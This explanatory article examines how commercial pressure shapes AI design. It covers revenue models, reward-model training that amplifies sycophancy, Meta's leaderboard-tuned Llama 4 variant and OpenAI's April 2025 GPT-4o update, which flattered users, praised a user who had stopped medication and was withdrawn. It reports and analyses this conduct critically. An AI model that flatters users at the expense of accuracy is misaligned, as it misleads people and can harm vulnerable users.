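# Commercial pressure on AI design: engagement, speed to market, robustness and truthfulness

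## What do AI companies sell, and what do they measure?

Commercial pressure on AI design is the influence that competition for users, customers and investors has on how companies build, test and release AI systems. Most of the debate about it concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies turn these models into chatbots, which answer people in conversation, and into agents, which also browse the web, write software or buy things on a user's behalf. Four American companies come up most often in the debate. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has an assistant called Meta AI and launched an agent called Muse in August 2026. All four count as frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time.

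Much of the worry about engagement comes from social media. Facebook and its rivals sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer, and critics say this shaped their products. Whether chatbots develop in the same way depends partly on how their makers earn money. AI companies get money from subscriptions, advertising, usage fees and investors, and heavier use does not help all of these equally.

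### Where the money comes from

A subscriber pays a fixed sum each month, while every answer costs the company computation. Take some invented numbers: a plan at $20 a month, and an average cost of one cent per answer. Someone who asks 300 questions a month costs $3 to serve and leaves the company $17. Someone who asks 3,000 costs $30, and the company loses $10. What matters more is how long people keep paying. If a share r of subscribers renews each month, the average subscription lasts 1/(1 − r) months, so a rise in r from 90% to 95% doubles it from ten months to twenty. With a price p, a cost c per answer and n answers a month, one subscriber is worth roughly

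(p − cn) / (1 − r)

over the whole subscription. Heavier use enters this formula twice. It shrinks the top directly, through cost, and it may also shrink the bottom, since people who have built a tool into their week are presumably slower to cancel. So a flat fee rewards the habit of coming back, and rewards long sessions only as far as they feed that habit.

Free users also cost money, and they bring in none unless they upgrade or see advertisements. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google has limited free Gemini accounts to the Flash-Lite model since 9 October 2026, and that the newer Gemini 4 Argon requires a paid plan. Google gave no reason, but two obvious possibilities are the cost of computation and the wish to sell upgrades.

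Advertising ties income to use most closely. Google's paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and the price of each click rose 4%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Together these give growth of about 12%, which matches the rise in search revenue that Xinhua reports for Google's parent company in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Roughly two thirds of the growth came from people clicking more. AI can increase advertising revenue without carrying advertisements itself. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), told analysts that people loved the AI features in Search and were "coming back to Search more", in a quarter when revenue from search and related advertising grew 19%. Search revenue can grow for other reasons, but Google clearly intends AI to bring more visits and so more advertising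 revenue. OpenAI now sells advertisements inside ChatGPT as well, at an annualized rate of $3 billion by early December, after a holiday shopping spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

Developers and businesses mostly pay by the amount they use. Their software sends requests to the model, and the company charges per token (a word or part of a word). More use immediately brings in more income, provided the price exceeds the cost of computation. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that higher usage drove the growth, while price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. In principle, charging per token rewards models that give needlessly long answers, but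 business customers see the bill and can compare suppliers if their software needs twice as many tokens for the same job. Falling prices suggest that some do.

AI companies also sell to investors, whose money covers the gap between income and spending. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of −109% for the third quarter, which means that OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar it took in. Anthropic is much nearer to break-even, but it has also raised $141 billion, of which it still holds $131 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors buy a share of future income rather than earning money from each conversation with a chatbot. Growth in users and revenue, and a high place in model rankings, are evidence that the income will come. Google and Meta can pay for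 much of their AI work from existing profits, which lets them build up use first and charge for it later. Rijo quotes Pichai as saying that for AI in Search the experience comes first, "followed by monetization".

### Users and revenue in late 2026

AI companies count users over different periods, which makes their figures hard to compare. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, said in early November that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. These are weekly users, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the same interview. Google's figure of more than 1 billion for the Gemini app is monthly. Anyone who opens an app in a given week also counts for that month, so an app's monthly count is at least as large as its weekly one, and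 often much larger. For example, the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had passed a billion monthly users by June 2026 (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*), but OpenAI's internal weekly count was still only approaching a billion at the end of July, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026).

Meta's best-known figure is its 3.64 billion daily users, reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, Associated Press, 2026). These are people who open Facebook, Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp, whether or not they use an AI feature.

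| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Users | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10bn | 1.2bn a week (ChatGPT, November) | Dina; Schwartz; IT之家 |
| Anthropic | $17bn | – | Nolan |
| Alphabet (Google) | $127.6bn, including $63.4bn from Search and related services and $30.7bn from Cloud | over 1bn a month (Gemini app) | Xinhua; Rijo |
| Meta | $64.6bn | 3.64bn a day (all its apps); over 10m Muse accounts in the US and Canada | Veiga |

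Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from products other than AI assistants. Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from a difference in accounting. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina notes. A count of users would mean little for a company that sells largely to businesses, as Anthropic does, because one customer's software can send more requests than thousands of people.

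News reports also quote "annualised" revenue, which is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, but its revenue for the quarter just ended, multiplied by four, was only $40 billion because sales had been rising. Sales then seem to have stopped rising. Annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

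Users move between products. The measurement firm Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans send to seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo, who cites these figures, notes that Comscore published no margins of error. Even if the estimates are off by several points, a leading company could lose a substantial part of its share within six months.

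What people ask chatbots for has also changed. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% of requests in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, according to the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's statistics on consumer use. Writing help fell from 34.1% to 21.4%, and the category that OpenAI calls practical guidance has been the largest since March 2025. To produce the figures, a language model sorted a million messages a month from adult users, with no person reading them. The data leave out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate work. The number of work requests may well have grown even as their share fell, because so many more people now use ChatGPT. The share also depends on the method, since an earlier OpenAI study with a different sample had already put non-work requests above 70% in mid-2025.

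Still, non-work use matters for truthfulness because bad personal advice can be hard to detect. A programmer whose code fails finds out within minutes, but someone who asks whether to confront a sister or leave a job may not learn for months, if ever, whether the advice was good. OpenAI shows advertisements only on its Free and Go plans, which also have the highest shares of requests unrelated to work, at about three quarters and 57.6% respectively.

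### How a model is made and measured

A chatbot reaches the public in four stages, though companies overlap and repeat them.

1. **Bulk training.** Engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. The result knows a great deal, but it tends to continue a question where a user would want an answer.
2. **Post-training.** The company now shapes how the model answers people. Staff and contractors write sample answers, and people or other models grade the model's attempts. The grades become a reward signal, a score that makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely in future. For mathematics or code the score can come from a check on whether the result is right. This stage settles much of the model's manner, including how warm it is and how readily it disagrees.
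3. **Pre-release testing.** The developer, and sometimes outsiders, measure what the model can do and try to provoke bad behaviour. Many frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when they find them.
4. **Release.** Often a small share of users gets the new model first. In an A/B test the company shows two versions to different random groups and compares how they behave. What it learns can go back into post-training, for this model or the next.

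Companies use several kinds of measurement across these stages. The simplest is the number of daily or weekly users, but new users can hide the loss of existing ones. Retention makes that loss visible because it is the share of a group of users who come back after a set time, though neither measure shows why they came back. If 1,000 people first try an app in the first week of March and 400 of them open it again in the first week of April, one-month retention is 40%.

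Ratings measure the answer itself more directly. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their replies, but few people press them, and those who do are probably not typical. In a side-by-side comparison, a person sees two answers and picks one. Public leaderboards turn thousands of these choices into a score, commonly on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of about 70 points means winning 60% of the time. Both methods record what someone thought of an answer just after reading it. People usually like correct answers, but they sometimes like confident wrong ones too.

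Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, generally with known solutions, and a company that tops one will advertise it. Unlike the other measures, most benchmarks measure correctness, but only on questions with an answer key, which excludes questions like "Is my novel any good?"

### Engaging, flattering, truthful, robust

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot a café plan that omits staff wages. *Engagement* is how much and how often she uses the product, such as four evenings a week and thirty messages a night. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating her at the expense of accuracy or her own interest, as when the chatbot calls the plan brilliant and doesn't mention the missing wages. *Truthfulness* is saying what is accurate and admitting uncertainty. A truthful chatbot points out the missing wages and says that it doesn't know what rents are like on her street. *Robustness* is behaving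 as intended under unusual, hostile or prolonged use. A robust chatbot still mentions the wages in the third hour of the conversation, after she has twice insisted that they don't matter.

By these definitions, a chatbot can be both engaging and truthful. She might come back four evenings a week because the chatbot caught the problem with the wages. People also return to a strict piano teacher, and to a weather forecast that is usually right. Long use therefore doesn't prove harm, and tracking weekly users doesn't mean a company has chosen to mislead anyone.

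To demonstrate a trade-off between truthfulness and popularity, researchers need to compare two versions of a product that are alike in other respects and find that the less truthful one gets more use or better ratings. Comparing this year's model with last year's is not enough, because a more capable model tends to be both more accurate and more popular. Accuracy and popularity therefore tend to rise together over time, even if the company could have traded some accuracy for some popularity at each release. Researchers would also need to show that companies choose the less truthful version, since managers can reject a version that gets better ratings.

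Critics of the industry make three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that companies, wanting people to come back, tune their products towards flattery or towards conversations that are hard to leave. The relevant evidence comes from experiments on users and records of what companies optimised. The second is that rivalry leads companies to release systems sooner than they themselves think wise. This could be true even of a company that sells only to businesses and doesn't try to increase the time people spend on its products. The relevant evidence is release dates, testing periods and what people inside the companies knew. The third is that pre-release testing and robustness work get less money and time than their value to society justifies. This could be true even of a company with no rivals, because much of the harm from a faulty model is an externality, meaning that it falls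 on people other than those who decide when to release the model.

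## How does what users like end up in a model's behaviour?

A company can act on users' tastes at several points. It can train a model on their ratings, test finished models on live users and keep the most popular one, adjust the features around the model, or tune a model to win votes on a public leaderboard. Any of these can introduce flattery, even if no one at the company wants it.

### From choices to scores

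Post-training needs a score for each answer, but people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give one a mark. Companies therefore collect choices and convert them into scores, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model assumes that each answer has a hidden strength p. The probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is

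p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If we write each strength as p = e^r, where the score r can be any number, the same probability becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

An answer's chance of being chosen depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Engineers then train a second language model, called a reward model, to produce a score instead of text. They give it pairs of answers that people have compared and adjust it until the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones. It can then score any number of answers that no person has seen.

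The data record which answer won, but usually not why. Suppose one reply calls the café plan brilliant, and judges prefer that reply because it is better laid out. The reward model may still learn to give higher scores for praise.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study an idealised version, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

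The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is how hard the company pushes towards the score. If a model flatters the café owner 10% of the time and is blunt otherwise, and the flattering answer scores one point higher, the flattering share rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 69% with β = 3. A model that never flattered would not start, because the formula multiplies the original share, which would be zero.

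Under the same formula, a model can also become more truthful. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common only if agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(β × score) than correcting ones. To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the top-scoring one, increasing the number of replies led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others.

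### Do people's choices favour agreement?

Much of the debate goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published rating data, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

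In another test, on 266 misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the error above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored below the endorsement 45% of the time. Training towards that reward model's scores increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The model was already sycophantic before this training began, which later summaries often left out.

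In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Working at Meta, they had an AI grader rate how far each answer sided with the user in three sets of human choices, including the data that Sharma and colleagues had used. In that set, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, a set of judgements from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user had a point.

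However, the exceptions matter for commercial chatbots. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, as people do when they press a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that judging replies to one's own questions makes sycophancy worse, because people whose questions rest on a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it. The Meta comparison is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't test it, since the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

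To find out when sycophancy appears, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier training on bulk text and sample answers. On an advice-giving test, for example, the rate rose from 41–53% after training on bulk text to 75–84% after training on sample answers.

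Sharma and colleagues were therefore right that ratings can favour agreement, but ratings are probably not the main source of agreement in these models. It is unknown whether this holds for ChatGPT or Meta AI, because the makers of the three models had no mass-market chatbot whose users' reactions they could train on. Preferences might also enter earlier than the comparison suggests, because companies often take sample answers from existing models, which may already have had preference training.

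### Mixing approval with accuracy

Companies rarely train a model on a single score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company's reward signals are meant to measure, and explains that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

Some invented numbers show how much the weights matter. A blunt answer to the café owner scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval gets a share w of the weight and accuracy the rest, the totals are

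blunt: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.7w exceeds 0.3, or when w is above 3/7 (about 43%). At 40% the blunt answer still leads by 0.74 to 0.72, but at 50% it trails by 0.70 to 0.75. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training. A company can make such a change without deciding to care less about accuracy, by adding another signal based on approval, as OpenAI did before its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

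The threshold also depends on which answers the model can produce. A tactful answer that mentions the missing wages might score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.7 for approval. It would beat the flattering answer as long as approval had less than 60% of the weight. Some of the apparent conflict between truth and popularity arises because the model delivers accurate answers tactlessly, which training can correct.

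*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how Meta researchers used feedback from Meta AI's users in training. They chose the heart emoji as their signal, which users attach to about one reply in a thousand, partly because it was associated with retention. New users' odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher for each extra ten percentage points of replies they gave hearts to on their first day. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and gave it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

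In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher. Offline helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores fell too. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers thought the lower weight struck a healthy balance.

This case documents each step by which users' reactions changed a model's manner, including the choice of a signal because it correlates with retention. Users often give a heart as they sign off, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the higher weight, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The training therefore did not produce a chatbot that was hard to leave. Han and colleagues did not measure truthfulness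 separately, so it is unclear whether the loss of helpfulness included a loss of accuracy.

### Choosing between finished models

Engagement can shape a model even if the model isn't trained on any measure of engagement. A company usually has several candidates for its next release, which differ because of their training data, reward weights and chance. If it tests them on users and releases the one they use most, it selects whatever traits are associated with heavy use.

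A developer might test eight candidate models whose sycophancy varies by accident and has a correlation of 0.5 with use. If both follow a bell curve, the most-used model will on average be 0.7 standard deviations more sycophantic than a typical candidate. Over five releases, each built on the last winner, sycophancy would rise by about 3.6 standard deviations if nothing else changed. With a correlation of -0.5, the same procedure would reduce sycophancy at the same rate. Whether an A/B test increases or reduces sycophancy therefore depends on whether users tire of flattery before the test ends.

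OpenAI confirms that it selects models this way. Its engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate. If the candidate passes initial checks, a small group of users tries it, and staff look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and "usage patterns". OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it repeated this selection. It does not say how much usage counted in each decision, so the claim that engagement has pushed its models steadily in one direction is an inference.

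Retention is more likely to influence a model's behaviour through selection between versions than through training. Han and colleagues found it hard to predict from a single reply whether someone would come back, which makes retention a poor reward signal, whereas an A/B test only requires counting who returned. Companies can also select a version before any user sees it. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted rate of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate in live tests. Han and colleagues proposed using this prediction, with checks on helpfulness and factual accuracy, to block releases that users would like less.

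### Memory, personality and other settings

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from text that the company puts in front of the user's message. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as to be warm or brief, or to end with a question. Memory adds notes on the user from earlier conversations. Staff can change both within hours, without retraining the model. In April 2025, OpenAI used a new system prompt as a stopgap against sycophancy while it prepared to withdraw the update.

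Adding memory can make an otherwise unchanged model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the user. A matching profile placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text slightly lowered it. The increase therefore seems to come partly from the presence of anyone's personal history, not only from knowledge of the user's beliefs. The messages were written to invite agreement, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase.

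The default personality affects more people than any optional setting because many users never change it. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and promised to offer several. Letting people choose a blunter assistant could reduce flattery, but others will choose a more flattering one.

Follow-up questions can come from training, as the Meta experiment shows, from an instruction to the model, or from a row of suggested replies under the answer. Separate software can decide when to send notifications, without involving the model. Product teams can test how each of these features affects retention, as they would with a button or a colour scheme. There is good evidence that settings change behaviour, but it does not establish that companies choose those settings to increase engagement.

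### What leaderboards reward

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' choices between two anonymous answers. A high ranking brings press coverage and impresses investors, so companies have reason to find out what voters like.

Voters on Chatbot Arena tend to prefer longer and more cheerful answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted models' scores to show how well each did against answers of similar length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect, and the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini down the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet up. A later LMArena analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added tone and emoji. LMArena reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but length still mattered over five times as much as any other feature. These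 are correlations, and longer answers may win partly because they contain more useful information.

Meta made the best-known attempt to exploit such tastes in April 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a family of models that anyone could download and advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released over 2,000 of the contests, in which this version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The unmodified Maverick then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the newsletter AiNews. Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist,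 later admitted in an interview quoted by The Decoder that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit".

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit covering 2 million contests and 243 models, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before the launch. They argue that companies gain an unfair advantage by testing many versions and publishing only the best score, and that the largest companies also received most of the voting data, which they could train on. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, a smaller competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

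The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena's organisers reply that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an equally strong model, and expect it to disappear as new votes arrive. They add that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows.

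Arena's estimate concerns the advantage a company gains through luck. If a company tests identical models and publishes the highest score, that score will fall as new votes come in. But if the versions really differ and voters prefer the chattiest, it will keep its lead. The organisers regard this as a benefit because companies learn which of their models is best, though that depends on how well voters can tell. Popularity influences design more through this lasting advantage than through luck.

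The Llama 4 case proves that a company tuned a model for votes, but not that the tuning reached the public, since the model people could download was a different one. Arena's rulebook as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions, but their scores are preliminary until new votes come in. A company may show a model on the leaderboard shortly before release only if the released model is identical. This requirement protects readers of the ranking, but a company that wants the extra points for a chatty style must now put that style into its product.

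### Why the measured quality wins

Economists have a general account of what happens when only part of a job is measurable. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker who divides effort between two tasks. Let t₁ and t₂ be the effort on each, a₁ and a₂ the pay per unit, and C the cost to the worker, which depends only on total effort. The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to make

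a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

as large as possible. An hour moved from the second task to the first changes the worker's pay by a₁ − a₂ and costs nothing extra. If the first task pays more, it gets all the effort. When the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and even a small bonus on the first draws effort away from it. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking for this reason. An employer who needs both tasks may do better with a fixed wage, provided the worker is willing to do some of each without a bonus.

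For a chatbot company, the first task is winning users' approval, which its servers record at almost no cost, and the second is being truthful, which may take an expert an hour to check. Han and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a fixed budget for optimisation meant that more weight on hearts left less for helpfulness and safety. But the economic result holds only when the tasks compete for effort. If clearer explanations make answers both more accurate and better liked, rewarding approval also improves truthfulness. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together and that the losses came from optimising heavily for hearts. One remedy they suggest is to count a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high.

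Customers can normally correct a company that measures the wrong thing by going elsewhere, but only if they notice the problem. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) used the term *credence goods* for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. Much of the personal advice people get from chatbots is hard to judge in the same way, although users can see at once whether an answer was quick, friendly and confident. Competition therefore improves the qualities customers can see, and improves accuracy mainly where errors are visible, as they are in code.

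## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people excessively. The episode is the best documented case of users' approval making a chatbot worse. OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake, and reporters later interviewed many of the people involved.

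### Why OpenAI relied on users' reactions

OpenAI had for some time been judging updates partly by how much users liked them. In its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024, the company announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers had changed.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, later described how much OpenAI relied on such preferences to train GPT-4o. According to passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked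 the model, so engineers kept using the method for later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI was also paying more attention to how often people returned to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and that some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure of success.

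### What changed in the model

The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, improvements to memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and it did not disclose how it weighted the signals or explain what the primary one measured.

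Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but together they could still favor flattery. In the café example, if approval starts at 35% of the weight and two changes each add five points, either change alone raises it to 40%, which is below the 43% at which the flattering answer wins, but both together raise it to 45%.

OpenAI's staff also mentioned other causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes a model designer who blamed unintended effects of the system prompt that came with the update. OpenAI's head of model behaviour said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. All these explanations could be partly right, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change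 at a time to show how much each contributed.

### The checks before release

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The update generally did well on these offline tests, which use a fixed set of messages. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022 and OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibited flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made this part of the launch process.

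OpenAI then A/B tested the remaining candidates with a small share of users. According to four employees, the version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI confirms that the test users liked the new model but does not mention whether they returned more often.

The last check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI admits that some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a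 Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

These accounts may describe the same complaint, since excessive praise is also a matter of tone. But if the channel existed before the launch, as the order of events in the article implies, OpenAI's version understates what its staff knew. Either way, OpenAI admits that it chose favourable numbers over its testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison praised OpenAI's second account for its detail and thought this choice was the biggest mistake it described.

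### Release and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's release notes mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users soon posted examples of more obvious changes. When asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law cites a more worrying case, in which a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth".

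By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the "most vocal users" hated HH, the version that users had preferred in the A/B test. The vocal users may not have been typical, and OpenAI has not published figures on how use changed over those few days, so most people may still have liked HH when the company withdrew it.

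Several things may explain the difference. An A/B test measures how many people prefer a version, but captures little of how strongly they feel. If 55 people in 100 slightly prefer the warmer answers and 45 find them unbearable, the warmer version wins. Flattery may also please people at first and irritate them later. And people in a small test don't usually compare their answers with each other. Someone who hears that her idea is brilliant may believe it until she sees that ChatGPT has told thousands of others the same.

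Small tests are also bad at detecting rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. Even if the new version was terrible for all of them, their reactions would hardly change the test's average results.

### The version that came back

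The rollback did not remove sycophancy from ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying", which would include GG. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

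Another account, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, names a version from November 2024 as the replacement. OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to "the previous GPT-4o version". This fits the *Times* account better, because OpenAI's release notes list an update on 27 March and none between then and 25 April.

GG remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Some families have sued. These cases cannot show how often such crises happen or how many a less flattering model would have prevented. But HH was available for only a few days, so an account of the harm that covers only HH would leave out the version people used for months.

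### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, but less if they keep coming back for it. The employees' account of the A/B test suggests that HH did well on return visits as well as immediate ratings.

The second account contained more specific promises about launch review:

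- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process.
- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- Some users would be able to try new versions early and comment on them.
- OpenAI would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them. There is some evidence that the company became quicker to reverse bad updates. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, in less than a week after automated monitoring detected more problematic content. That update was meant to adjust the length of answers, so the case provides little evidence about sycophancy.

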